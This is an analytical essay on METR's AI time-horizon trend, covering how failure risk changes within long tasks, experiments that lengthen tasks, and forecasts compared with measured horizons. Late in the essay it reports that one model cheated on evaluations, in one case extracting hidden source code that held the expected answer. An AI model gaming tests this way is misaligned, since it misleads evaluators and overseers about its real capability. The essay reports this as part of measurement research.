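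The risk may appear to decline because the average combines tasks of different difficulty, even if it stays constant within each task. In the 51% example, the risk per part is constant within every project, at either zero or 20%. Yet if the projects had 32 parts instead of 16, the average success rate would fall only from 51% to 50%, because nearly all the harder projects would already have failed. Someone who saw only the averages would think the risk had almost disappeared after the sixteenth hour. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025.

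Zhao proved that any curve of METR's usual form with a steepness of 1 or less could come from tasks that each have a constant risk, provided the risk varies between tasks. When Zhao simulated such tasks, the fitted *k* was 0.53, although the true value was 1. The anonymous submission that Zhao credits used repeated runs of the same tasks to allow for these differences. Its estimates of *k* for METR's data were above 1, which would mean the risk rises. Those estimates still depend on the prefix assumption that the first steps of a long task are as hard as the same steps given as a separate task.

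Evaluators could partly answer this question with subtask sampling, by comparing a model's success on parts from the second hour and the fourteenth hour of the same projects. If the later parts are easier, that would help explain a declining risk of failure. But since every part begins from a clean state, evaluators couldn't tell from this comparison whether a model performs better or worse after 13 hours of its own work.

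### Why a thousand short tasks don't make a long one

METR's rules are meant to exclude long tasks built by joining short ones, though these would be much easier to make. It counts 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. In METR's note on the measure's limitations, Kwa wrote that a time horizon measures how much serial human labor a model can replace, and separate problems don't have to be done one after another. For the same reason, METR doesn't count a search for particular facts in ten million words of text as a long task. Its example of a long task is debugging a complex system in which each repair exposes new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried.

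Without the rule, horizons would be hard to interpret. A model that solves 99% of one-hour problems has about a 1 in 23,000 chance of solving 1,000 of them without a mistake. Counting those 1,000 problems as one task would make the model seem unable to do 1,000-hour tasks, even though it could solve about 99% of the problems.

The 16-part project is compatible with the rule if each hour-long part needs the result of the one before, because 16 people then couldn't have split up the original work. Once the checkpoints have been saved, they can attempt the parts at the same time. For METR's debugging example, the checkpoint would also need a record of the failed repairs, because the code alone doesn't show what the worker had ruled out.

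The rule helps keep task length meaningful, but it may also make the longer tasks in METR's own suite more likely to require specialized knowledge. *5 Hypotheses for Why Models Fail on Long Tasks* reports that many of these tasks are cryptography or machine learning problems that require such knowledge, perhaps because these problems are hard to split. According to the post, this probably doesn't explain many of the failures on METR's suite, since models seem to know these fields well, but it may matter more for long tasks in general.

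*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai et al., 2026) lengthens tasks in two ways. One joins independent tasks, such as stacking some cubes and then lining up some spheres. METR's rule would exclude most of these, although they require a little coordination, since the robot has to check that it hasn't knocked over the first stack. The other inserts steps that the model can't skip, such as one or two extra permission checks in an operating system task. These steps depend on earlier ones, so nobody could hand them to a second worker. But ten more permission checks are probably easier than extra hours of programming on a real project, where the later problems are often new.

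## Experiments that lengthen the same task

Adding permission checks to an operating-system task at least leaves the rest of the task unchanged. METR's results don't allow this kind of comparison, because each task has a single length. The data can't show whether a model does worse on the first hour of an eight-hour project than on the same hour of work given as a separate task. Researchers who lengthen one task can check this directly and find out what else changes when they add steps.

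### Why results from the end of a task aren't enough

Anyone who uses METR's results to work out how the risk of failure changes during a task, as Ord did with the half-life model, must make the prefix assumption. Under this assumption, the first 24 steps of a 48-step task, for example, are as hard as the same 24 steps on their own.

Suppose a model completes 90% of 24-step tasks and 45% of 48-step tasks. If the prefix assumption holds, the model gets through the first half of a long task 90% of the time and then finishes in half of those cases, so the second half is much riskier than the first. But it might instead get through the first half only 60% of the time and finish in 75% of those cases, which would make the second half safer than the first. Both cases give the same 45% completion rate on long tasks, so only a check at step 24 can distinguish them.

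The same ambiguity arises whenever success falls as tasks get longer. Zhao showed that an analyst can always draw a single declining curve through such results and treat each short task as the beginning of a longer one. This account fits the results exactly, whatever happened on the early steps.

A higher success rate on 48-step tasks than on 24-step tasks would contradict the assumption, because a model can't complete 48 steps more often than it completes the first 24 of them. Repeated runs could reveal a less obvious contradiction. If a model always solved half of the 24-step tasks and never solved the other half, the assumption implies that it would fail every run of half the comparable 48-step tasks. A 50% chance of success on every 48-step task would therefore refute the assumption, even though the average success rate is the same. But if extra length makes the early steps harder, success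 usually just falls faster as tasks get longer, which doesn't reveal that the assumption is wrong.

Even if the prefix assumption is true, the success curve alone can't show how risk changes, because differences in difficulty between tasks can make a constant or rising risk look like a falling one. A curve with a steepness of 0.8 could come from tasks whose risk falls (*k* = 0.8), stays constant (*k* = 1) or rises (*k* = 2), depending on how much the tasks differ. Running each task twice would help distinguish these cases, because at the 50% horizon both runs would succeed on 33% of tasks if the risk falls, 36% if it is constant and 43% if it rises.

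Zhao applied this method to METR's repeated runs and found no sign of falling risk. On the January 2026 suite, the estimates suggested rising risk for nine of the ten models with the longest horizons, but the result was no longer clear for any of the ten when Zhao used only tasks with measured human times. The calculation also depends on the prefix assumption, so Zhao tested that separately.

### The same steps inside a longer task

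Zhao's experiments used simple arithmetic that a program can check at every step. The model gets a starting number and two lists. At each step it multiplies the current number by the next entry in one list and adds the next entry in the other, so 3 becomes 7 if the entries are 2 and 1. Every result is a single digit. The 24-step version of a task uses the same starting number and list entries as the first 24 steps of the 48-step version, so the correct answers to those steps are identical.

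Zhao ran four experiments, each with 100 new tasks and eight runs per task at each length. Three of them used Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, and the fourth used OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which has about 20 billion. Zhao wrote down the main tests before seeing the results, though not in a public registry. In every comparison, the models did worse on the shared steps when the task was longer:

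| Experiment | Lengths compared | Drop on the shared steps | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, pilot | 24 and 48 steps | 15.5 points | 10.7 to 20.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, replication | 24 and 48 steps | 14.0 points | 9.8 to 18.4 |
| Same replication, recommended settings | 24 and 48 steps | 12.8 points | 8.3 to 17.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, split into causes | 24 and 48 steps | 9.5 points | 5.1 to 14.1 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 48 and 96 steps | 31.5 points | 26.0 to 36.7 |

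In the pilot, 697 of 800 runs got the first 24 steps right when the task ended there, but only 573 of 800 did when it continued to step 48. Accuracy was lower in the longer version for 65 of the 100 tasks, higher for 17 and the same for 18.

Some of the gpt-oss-20b drop came from runs that never gave a usable answer, which Zhao counted as failures. There were 69 of these among the 800 runs at 96 steps. Even if all 69 had been correct on the shared steps, the drop would still have been at least 22.8 points.

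With the recommended settings, Qwen3-8B did equally well on the first six steps whether the task had 24 steps or 48. By step 18 the gap was 2 points, and by step 24 it was 12.8. Among runs that were correct up to step 18, 1.8% went wrong in the next six steps when the task had 24 steps, compared with 13.4% when it had 48. For gpt-oss-20b, the difference also appeared well before the end of the shorter task.

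These data also show how the risk of failure changes within a run, without relying on the prefix assumption. If a model has a chance *p* of getting through 24 steps and the risk doesn't grow, its chance of getting through 48 should be at least *p*². Qwen3-8B's success rate over 48 steps was 50 to 63 percentage points below the average of *p*², so the risk must have grown during at least some of the tasks. In the same test at 96 steps, gpt-oss-20b was 13 points below.

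Zhao also gave Qwen3-8B the second half of the long task as a new 24-step task, starting from the correct number. The model's error rate returned to what it was on an ordinary short task. This supports the concern that subtask sampling makes parts of a project look too easy because each part gets a clean start.

### Longer lists or more steps

Doubling the number of steps also doubled the length of the lists in the prompt. To separate these changes, Zhao gave the model lists of 48 entries but told it to output only the first 24 values. Zhao also tried the same instruction with lists of 24 entries, in case the extra sentence itself made a difference. Comparing all the versions splits the total drop into three parts:

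| Change to the task | Qwen3-8B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
| Longer lists | 11.5 points | 16.9 points |
| More steps requested (and the extra sentence removed) | 1.3 points | 11.4 points |
| Extra sentence added | −3.3 points | 3.3 points |
| Total drop | 9.5 points | 31.5 points |

A negative number means that the change helped, and the gpt-oss-20b column doesn't add up exactly because of rounding.

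Zhao designed the experiment to vary only length and used a task with no vague goals or rare knowledge, but lengthening the task also made the lists longer. For both models, the longer lists had a larger estimated effect than the extra steps or any other factor. Most researchers who lengthen a realistic task will have far less control over its other characteristics.

Once the lists were long, asking for more steps had no clear effect on Qwen3-8B but did affect gpt-oss-20b, for which the longer lists accounted for only about half of the total effect. Input size therefore doesn't explain everything, and two models are too few to say how much it usually contributes.

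The longer lists added 144 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) to Qwen3-8B's prompt, a tiny fraction of what the model can read. Perhaps the model more often uses a nearby entry by mistake when the list is longer. Of 100 first errors on steps 19 to 24 of the long task, 74 matched the result of using an entry one or two places from the correct one. With such small numbers, though, many of these matches could be coincidences. In a larger set of 1,066 errors, 727 matched an entry one or two places away, but 402 matched one five or six places away. The model also wrote 1.42 times as much when the lists were longer, so the experiment can't separate the effect of a harder lookup from that of a longer chain of reasoning.

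It is unknown whether this happens in METR's suite. An eight-hour software task may well start with a larger codebase than a one-hour task, which could make even the first file the model edits harder to find. Zhao considers this an open question about agent benchmarks. A first step would be to compare how much material METR's tasks provide at the start.

### When the history grows instead of the input

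*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) lengthened a task without changing its lookup list, a dictionary that assigns a number between −99 and 99 to each of a set of five-letter words. On every turn, the model receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. The task requires no planning or outside knowledge, because the prompt supplies both the procedure and the dictionary.

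All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet even for Qwen3-32B, the best model in this test, the chance of an error-free run fell below 50% within 15 turns. At a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, it would take 69 turns to fall that far. Accuracy on individual turns also declined as the task went on.

To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. Smaller models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start even with a perfect history, so the length of the text alone reduced their accuracy. Models with more than 200 billion parameters largely avoided this drop. But all the models tested, including the largest, became less accurate as the share of errors in their history increased. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning, and suggest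 that a model trained to continue text may also continue a pattern of mistakes.

Comparing the same turn with different histories avoids a small confound in the ordinary runs. The running total tends to drift away from zero, typically reaching several hundred by turn 100, so later additions involve larger numbers than early ones.

Self-conditioning disappeared in Qwen3 models that reason before answering. Their accuracy at turn 100 was the same even if every earlier answer was wrong. Since the leading models now reason before answering, self-conditioning probably explains less about them than about the early models in METR's trend. However, Sinha and colleagues also found the effect in more realistic agent benchmarks, including GAIA.

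Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, used a 400-step bookkeeping task to test which skills fail as a task gets longer. On each step, Qwen3-8B (with reasoning turned off) had to add two numbers, update a count of the records so far, and recognize any record code it had already seen. In 20 runs, the count was never wrong, and addition errors stayed at about 0.4% per step. Errors in recognizing repeated codes rose from 0.19% per step in the first half to 1.1% in the second.

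Codes that had appeared 5 or 40 steps earlier were no harder to recognize late in the task than near the start, so the model hadn't simply become worse at the same job. Many of the late errors involved codes from 150 or 300 steps earlier, and gaps that long can't occur near the start. In other errors, the model mistook new codes for ones it had already seen. These rose from 1 to 39 as the list of codes to remember got longer. The added steps looked the same as the early ones but required more memory, so here too, lengthening the task also changed another of its characteristics.

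Serval then put a block of irrelevant text before each step, which made the prompt about 14% longer by step 100. The count went wrong in all 20 runs, while the additions were hardly affected. In another test, Serval changed one of the model's earlier counts by 10. Without reminders, the model carried the error forward in every run. When each message included a reminder of the true count, the model corrected the error within two steps. Whether a longer task is harder may therefore depend on mundane details, such as whether the software around the model keeps track of its progress.

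### Joining tasks that the model can already do

Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition*, put several unrelated questions into one prompt. They used only questions that the model had answered correctly in all three attempts when asked alone, then measured its accuracy on single questions again. Without that second measurement, lucky answers in the first three attempts could have made the drop in accuracy on combined questions look too large.

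Claude Opus 5's per-question accuracy fell by about 7 percentage points when it received ten difficult science questions together. Most of the smaller open models lost more. If errors were independent, a model would be less likely to get all ten questions right, but its accuracy on each one would stay the same.

The models also did less reasoning per question. In the typical case, reasoning per question was proportional to the number of questions raised to the power −0.54, so with ten questions the models did about 29% of their usual reasoning on each. They cut reasoning by about the same share on hard and easy questions, but accuracy fell mainly on the questions that normally needed long reasoning. To check whether the shorter reasoning explained this, Li and colleagues cut off the model's reasoning on single questions at the same point. Accuracy fell even further, and again it fell most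 on the questions that needed long reasoning.

On two sets of short factual and common-sense questions, which needed little reasoning, most models did slightly better when they answered several at once. METR's rule against joined tasks would exclude all of these prompts, but they show that a model able to do every part of a longer assignment can still fail because it puts less work into each part.

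This can't fully explain Zhao's results. When Zhao wrote out each calculation separately, so that no step needed the previous answer or a lookup, doubling the length lowered accuracy on the first 24 calculations by 3.6 points and the model wrote slightly less per step, as Li and colleagues would predict. But on the original task, the model did worse in the longer version even though it wrote more per step (195 tokens instead of 144).

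*A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (Hou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested whether five leading models of 2025, including GPT-5, could repeat a single operation up to hundreds of times without tools. In one task, the models had to replace every letter in a string with the next letter of the alphabet. Accuracy stayed high on short strings and then collapsed at a length between 7 and 344 operations, depending on the model and the task.

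In all 19 combinations of model and task that Hou and colleagues analyzed, accuracy fell more steeply as length increased than it would under a constant, independent risk of error. METR's success curves fall less steeply than a constant risk would predict. One likely reason is that software tasks of the same length may differ in difficulty, while random strings of the same length are about equally hard.

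Hou and colleagues suggest that errors at one position affect others, but their results don't establish this. They scored only whole answers, so the steeper fall could come from more errors late in the string or more errors everywhere, the ambiguity that Zhao described. They also put ten problems in each prompt, so adding ten letters to every string added 100 to the prompt. Li and colleagues' results suggest that the grouping itself could have reduced the effort models put into each string.

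### More human time without much more difficulty

Steps are not human time, and some kinds of extra work take people much longer without causing models much trouble. Sinha and colleagues measured how many lookups and additions a model could complete in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120. At ten seconds per step, a person would need about six hours for 2,176, more than twice GPT-5's 50% horizon on METR's suite. (METR's rule against joined tasks might exclude such a sum too.)

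An online commenter on METR's paper made a similar point about programming. A data-conversion script takes a person two or four times as long to write if the data have many more fields of a similar kind, but the commenter's impression was that the extra fields affect a model's success much less than METR's curve would suggest. The comment gave no test results. The experiment would be easy to run, since METR's suite already contains a data-conversion task to start from.

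### Lengthening tasks for agents

Wang and colleagues built the HORIZON benchmark by joining tasks or inserting extra steps. It covers work closer to what people want agents to do, involving websites, operating systems, databases and a simulated pair of robot arms. They collected more than 3,100 runs, mainly with GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4. They made each level of the benchmark include all the tasks from the level below, plus longer ones, to keep the kind of task and the scoring constant.

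As tasks were lengthened, success usually held steady or declined slowly at first, then dropped sharply. The drop came after very few extensions for website tasks and much later for operating system and database tasks, while robot tasks became much harder almost immediately. The effect of an extra subtask evidently depends on the kind of work.

The benchmark doesn't show that length alone caused these drops. Wang and colleagues lengthened tasks by increasing their "compositional depth", a measure that counts nested goals and decision points, so longer tasks also required more planning. Their choice of starting tasks could also exaggerate the initial drop. For websites and operating systems, they kept only tasks that GPT-5-mini had completed in a baseline run. Some of those successes were probably lucky, so the success rate would have fallen a little on a second try even if the tasks had stayed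 the same length.

Real agents may go wrong most often in planning. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had an AI annotator read the full records of 95 failed runs by teams of agents. The median failure began 18% of the way through the run, and failures most often started with a wrong decision or an invented fact. In Zhao's arithmetic, by contrast, Qwen3-8B's errors built up later. But the annotator was told to look for the earliest fault that led to the failure, which favors early steps, and the study had no shorter versions of the same tasks for comparison.

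The artificial tasks provide much better evidence about causes. Because Zhao's models received the same first 24 steps at both lengths, the difference in accuracy must come from something in the longer prompt, and testing further versions of the prompt could narrow down what it was. But these tasks involve almost no planning or exploration. Zhao and Serval also used small models, so their results may not carry over to the models that now lead METR's trend.

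Evaluators could try the same design on realistic work. For example, they could ask a model to repair one fault in a program in some runs, and in others to repair that fault and then several more that depend on it, and check the first repair in both cases. Benchmarks that already run each task several times would mainly need to record whether each run was still correct at the checkpoint.

This would be harder for a project that starts from nothing. A programmer with an hour to build a small tool may put everything in one file, while a programmer with a week may spend the first hour deciding how to organize the code. Both approaches are sensible, but they leave the two projects without a shared first hour to compare. An evaluator could tell both programmers exactly how to start, but making that decision may be part of what makes the longer project hard.

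## Predicting models and tasks that were not used to fit the trend

Evaluators can also test the trend without lengthening any task, by using it to predict results that nobody had when they fitted it. What a correct prediction proves depends on whether the models, the tasks or both were new. Each cell here gives the explanation that a correct prediction would rule out:

| | Tasks used in the fit | New tasks |
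|---|---|---|
| Models used in the fit | None, because the analyst drew the line through these results | The trend depends on the particular tasks, or on a confound that the new tasks don't share |
| New models | The trend came from chance or from the choice of models | All of these |

Testing new models on old tasks cannot reveal a stable confound. In the earlier example, extra missing requirements in longer tasks raised the doubling time from four months to six. Later models would face the same tasks with the same missing requirements, so their horizons would follow the six-month trend and the forecast would be accurate. To detect the confound, an evaluator needs tasks whose instructions are equally complete at every length, where the horizon would double every four months.

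New tasks of the same kind wouldn't show whether the trend holds for other kinds of tasks. For example, Fithian and Nguyen used cross-validation to predict results on unseen task families, but those families came from the same suite and also had clear goals and automatic scoring.

### New models on the old tasks

By early 2025 there were two plausible rates to extrapolate. METR's headline line, fitted to models since 2019, doubled about every seven months. Recent models had been improving faster. On the original suite, METR later put the doubling time for models released since the start of 2024 at 109 days, a little under four months. Starting from one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, the two rates give these horizons for later models:

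| Model | Seven-month doubling | Four-month doubling | Measured, original suite | Measured, January 2026 suite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (April 2025) | 1 h 11 min | 1 h 20 min | 1 h 34 min | 2 h 1 min |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 1 h 43 min | 2 h 32 min | 2 h 18 min | 3 h 34 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 2 h 27 min | 4 h 43 min | 4 h 49 min | 5 h 20 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 3 h 6 min | 7 h 8 min | Not measured | About 12 h |

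METR's headline doubling time of seven months was a poor forecast, since it was too slow for every model. The four-month doubling time predicted results well on the original suite but was too slow on the revised one. Models therefore kept improving after METR published its trend, which is evidence against the trend being a fluke.

The faster rate fails when extended back to older models. METR's first fit used only models from 2023 and 2024, so it was unknown whether older models would lie on the same line. Extending a four-month doubling time back six years from Claude 3.7 Sonnet gives GPT-2 a horizon of about 0.014 seconds, but METR measured about two seconds. A seven-month doubling time gives 2.8 seconds, but that isn't a successful prediction because METR used GPT-2 to fit the seven-month line.

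GPT-2's horizon is longer than the recent trend implies. This could be because progress sped up, or because SWAA questions are easier for their length than HCAST tasks. GPT-2's horizon comes entirely from SWAA, so extending the trend back to GPT-2 changes the tasks as well as the models.

Individual forecasters' expectations have been both too high and too low. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, recalled finding reasonably compelling arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant an eight-hour horizon by August. GPT-5's horizon was a little over two hours. Greenblatt put the doubling time at around 135 days in 2025 and 185 in 2024, somewhat faster than the historical rate but without a very large jump. Cotra's forecast of 24 hours for the end of 2026 soon looked too low, and Cotra raised it to 100 hours, according to daily.dev's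 summary of the newsletter Import AI.

A trend can also break when the tasks stay the same. *Think Fast*, a 2026 study, measured horizons for models that have to answer without writing out their reasoning. Using data up to April 2026, its median forecast was that these horizons could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the same tasks and estimated a horizon of probably 15 to 40 minutes, years ahead of the forecast. The model did much better on puzzles and other tasks that need several steps of reasoning in a row. The estimate is rough because the model had nearly reached the top of the suite.

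### Why one new model is a weak test

The confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 on the original suite ran from less than two hours to more than 20 hours, so it included both forecasts. As *You're gonna need a bigger boat* points out, even the intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially, although the models came out 15 months apart and the later one was plainly more capable.

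Several models above the trend line are stronger evidence than one, but less so than they seem, because they all attempted the same tasks. If the human times for the four-hour tasks are too long, every model that can do those tasks gets too long a horizon and may appear to beat the forecast. Claude Opus 4.6 is more informative on its own, because its interval of 5.3 to 66 hours excludes the seven-month forecast of about three hours.

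Corrections to the analysis have also affected recent models most. In March 2026, METR (2026) fixed a mistake in how it fitted the success curves, which lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, or about a third of a doubling, and earlier models' by less. Even after the fix, Claude Opus 4.6 was nearly two doublings above the seven-month line.

The choice of models affects the trend less than it might. METR doesn't measure every release, and in May 2026 it had no time horizons for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Grok 4.3. METR said that its capacity is limited and that it tends to prioritize evaluations that help assess the risks of autonomous AI. Leaving out a weak model doesn't change a trend in the best models, but leaving out a record-setter makes progress look slower until METR measures another model at least as good.

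By mid-2026, new models' results on the old tasks no longer provided a clean test of the trend. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that the suite was unreliable above 16 hours. In June, METR (2026) reported that its result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated cheating. The model's detected cheating rate was higher than that of any public model METR had tested with its standard agent program. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. Such a run doesn't show that the model can do the task, but counting it as a failure may hide that the model could have done it honestly.

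### From one hour to 27 hours

Kinniment and colleagues reported in November 2026 that public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The best model in March 2025 had a horizon of about one hour. Over the 20 months between them, the two doubling times give:

$$1\text{ h} \times 2^{20/7} \approx 7\text{ h} \qquad\qquad 1\text{ h} \times 2^{20/4} = 32\text{ h}$$

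The November figure is close to the four-month forecast and nearly four times the seven-month forecast. An increase from one hour to 27 hours is about 4.75 doublings, or one doubling every 4.2 months.

This result belongs in the bottom right cell of the table, since both the models and many of the tasks were new. But the change of tasks makes the agreement hard to interpret. The starting point and end point come from different suites, so any difference in difficulty between tasks of equal length in the two suites would look like faster or slower progress.

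Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours on the older suite in February 2026. If the 27-hour horizon were on the same scale, the horizon would have taken about eight months to double. Yet Kinniment and colleagues estimate the current doubling time at about 3.6 months. At that rate, a one-hour horizon would have grown to 47 hours in 20 months, not 27. The new tasks may be harder for models than older tasks of the same length. If the horizon doubled steadily every 3.6 months and reached 27 hours, the best model of March 2025 would have had a horizon of about 34 minutes on the new tasks, rather than an hour. The faster rate may also apply only to more recent models.

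The result also depends on the human times, and many of the longest are estimates rather than measurements. If the true horizon were half as long, 13.5 hours, the doubling time since March 2025 would be 5.3 months. If it were twice as long, the doubling time would be 3.5 months. The result would fall on the seven-month line only if the listed times were nearly four times the true ones.

The same problem affects Cotra's forecasts. The first, 24 hours, can no longer be tested as Cotra intended, although it looks remarkably accurate next to the November figure. It was about the older suite, on which models had already reached 16 hours by spring and METR had stopped trusting any longer estimates. The revised forecast, 100 hours, looks much too high next to the November figure.

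### The same models on a revised suite

METR's January 2026 revision of its task suite is a better test of how much the tasks matter, because METR ran many of the same models on both versions. Of the 228 tasks in the revised suite, 102 were unchanged.

| Models included | Doubling time, original suite | Doubling time, revised suite |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
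| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The doubling time for models since 2023 fell by about a fifth. This reflects lower horizon estimates for early models as well as higher estimates for strong models, whose abilities the added long tasks can measure better. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55% and Claude Opus 4.5's by only 11%.

Between the March 2023 version of GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, the horizon doubled 5.7 times on the original suite and 6.5 times on the revised one. About four fifths of the difference comes from GPT-4's lower horizon on the revised suite. METR ran that version of GPT-4 on the old software both times, so the new testing software can't explain the drop. GPT-4's horizon of a few minutes is in Fithian and Nguyen's flat stretch, where a small change in measured ability can change the horizon a lot.

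The unchanged figure for the full period is only partly reassuring. METR didn't rerun GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, so it reused their old horizons. Those early points stayed fixed, while horizons fell in the middle of the period and rose at the end. The average slope therefore stayed the same, but a straight line fitted the points slightly less well.

METR noted that the new doubling time was within the old confidence interval of 129 to 211 days, but explained that this is weak reassurance because the interval describes how much the result might vary with an entirely new set of tasks, and most of these tasks were not new. METR concluded that it needed to define more carefully which tasks it wanted to measure. Revising part of the suite was enough to move the doubling time by a fifth, so smaller differences between one year's pace and another's are weak evidence of a real change.

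*WeirdML Time Horizons* applied the time-horizon method to another suite, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems, with language models estimating how long a median AI researcher would need without AI help. A single curve fitted the results well for models from June 2023 to February 2026. This is evidence that steady growth doesn't depend on METR's particular tasks. But programs score these problems too, and AI developers care a great deal about machine learning, so the benchmark shares the characteristics that critics worry about most.

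### Work that is hard to score

The November 2026 suite goes further by including open-ended work relevant to AI research. Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually matched or beat the skilled people they tested on coding and optimization. Models did much worse when success depended on judgment. According to Newsroom America, they failed to design useful AI evaluations and were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

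The contrast is consistent with what developers can train models to do. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, is hard to apply to choices such as which research direction to pursue, because it may take months to find out whether a choice was good. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the more creative evaluations and wasn't surprised that models did worse on them.

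These results show that a horizon of 27 hours doesn't apply to every kind of work, but they don't yet show that the doubling time is wrong for the other kinds. The need for judgment might lower the whole trend line without changing its slope, as poor vision apparently does for computer use. Kinniment and colleagues reported that models are improving on hard-to-score tasks too. To compare the rates of improvement, they would need to test models released at different times on such tasks of several lengths.

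Data from inside AI companies suggest a larger gap. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared OpenAI's and Google's figures for their own internal work with the horizons the METR trend predicts for the same models. At 80% reliability, the predicted horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

Naam converted those models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into horizons instead of using METR measurements. The conversion may make horizons too long. It gives an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models on September 1, about as long as the 50% horizon that METR reported in November, although 80% horizons are usually several times shorter than 50% horizons. Naam's ratios still put OpenAI's internal 80% horizon at about 12 minutes on that date, which is far too short for the conversion alone to explain.

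Naam discusses the objection that real work also includes requests nobody could fulfill. Suppose 15% of requests at every length are impossible, and the model's success on the rest follows METR's curve with a steepness of 0.8. To succeed 80% of the time overall, the model must succeed on 94% of the possible requests. Its 80% horizon is less than a fifth of what it would be if every request were possible, so impossible requests could account for a factor of more than five out of the 33.

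Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the trend implied. This is a more serious challenge because it concerns the doubling time, which a fixed share of impossible requests would not change. But four months is a short period, and employees probably give harder work to better models. If they do, the horizon on real requests would grow more slowly than the models' ability to do any fixed set of requests.

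*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from the work of Epoch AI, a research organization. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch's index. Because every model was given the same tasks, repeating the test with later models would directly measure progress on them.

### Whether the method makes the line straight

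*How to game the METR plot* raises a different objection. METR assumes that success follows the S-shaped logistic curve described earlier. The post argues that under this assumption, horizons grow exponentially almost automatically whenever new models solve a few more tasks. To demonstrate this, it discards the results on individual tasks and keeps only each model's average score. With one fixed steepness for every model, it recovers the straight line from the average scores alone.

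The reason is that METR's tasks cover a huge range of lengths. From one second to 30 hours is about 16.7 doublings. If the tasks were spread evenly over that range on a logarithmic scale, each doubling of the horizon would add about 6 percentage points to the average score:

$$\text{doublings of the horizon} \approx 16.7 \times \text{gain in average score}$$

A commenter on the post gave average scores of 66% for o3, 70% for GPT-5 and 75% for Claude Opus 4.5. The 9-point gain from o3 to Claude Opus 4.5 implies 1.5 doublings of the time horizon, and METR's published horizons for the two models, 94 and 289 minutes, are 1.6 doublings apart. The critic is therefore right that the horizons contain little information beyond the average score. Fithian and Nguyen's finding that ability estimates reproduce METR's plot almost exactly also supports this.

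But the formula does not include dates. The line is straight only if average scores rise at a steady rate, which no curve-fitting assumption can ensure. If scores had risen by 10 points in one year, 5 in the next and 2.5 in the year after, the horizon would have grown by factors of 3.2, 1.8 and 1.3, and the line would have bent.

A METR employee replaced the logistic curve with a crude straight-line fit and still found exponential growth. Another commenter estimated success near each task length without assuming any overall shape for the curve, and got a similar trend with wider margins of error. The critic then began to think that the logistic fit doesn't matter, and guessed that the trend would have failed only if models had made no progress for months.

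Kwa replied that METR deliberately built the suite to span many orders of magnitude, and that the research had to establish that success falls along a logistic curve as human time rises. Kwa also thought that an exponential scale matches everyday experience, because people naturally break a task into several simpler ones. For example, getting groceries consists of driving to the store, shopping and driving back. If each level of complexity multiplies the number of simple steps, human time grows exponentially with the level.

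The critic also doubted that length predicts success for tasks longer than a minute. When a commenter removed SWAA, the slope barely changed, from −0.072 to −0.076 per doubling of length, but the share of variation in success rates explained by length fell from 83% to 51%. A member of METR's team answered that a narrower range of lengths always lowers this share. If every task took 47 minutes, length would explain none of the variation, however important it was. METR had built SWAA partly to widen the range.

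The conversion of scores into horizons is automatic, but the steady improvement is a real finding about models. Lewis adds that no measure of AI capability has units of equal size, so whether progress counts as exponential depends on the scale. In one year, the horizon on METR's plot tripled while the average score rose by less than 10 percentage points.

An average score is the same whether a model fails the long tasks or the short ones. So if average scores are enough to produce the straight line, as in the critic's demonstration, the line can't be evidence that length is what makes tasks hard. That evidence has to come from looking at which tasks models fail.

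### Training on similar tasks

The same critic made the stronger point that companies can train models on problems like those in HCAST. Companies have commercial reasons to target the same skills, and OpenAI has openly done so for its Codex programming models. The critic doesn't accuse companies of doing this to improve their position on the plot.

The critic wrote that solving one or two more tasks would lengthen the horizon significantly. The formula above suggests a smaller effect, since solving two more of the 170 tasks raises the average by 1.2 percentage points and lengthens the horizon by about 15%. The effect could be larger if the tasks come from small families, which METR gives more weight, or if they also change the steepness of the curve. Training that improves performance on a whole category of tasks is a bigger concern than a few lucky successes.

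Such training makes the results of new models on old tasks a weaker test of the trend. Each new model may have practiced on more problems like those in the suite, so the trend can continue even if ability on other work grows more slowly. Keeping tasks private protects against leaked answers but not against this kind of practice, because the private tasks cover the same subjects and are scored the same way as the practice problems. It is more useful to compare the trend with performance on work that developers haven't targeted.

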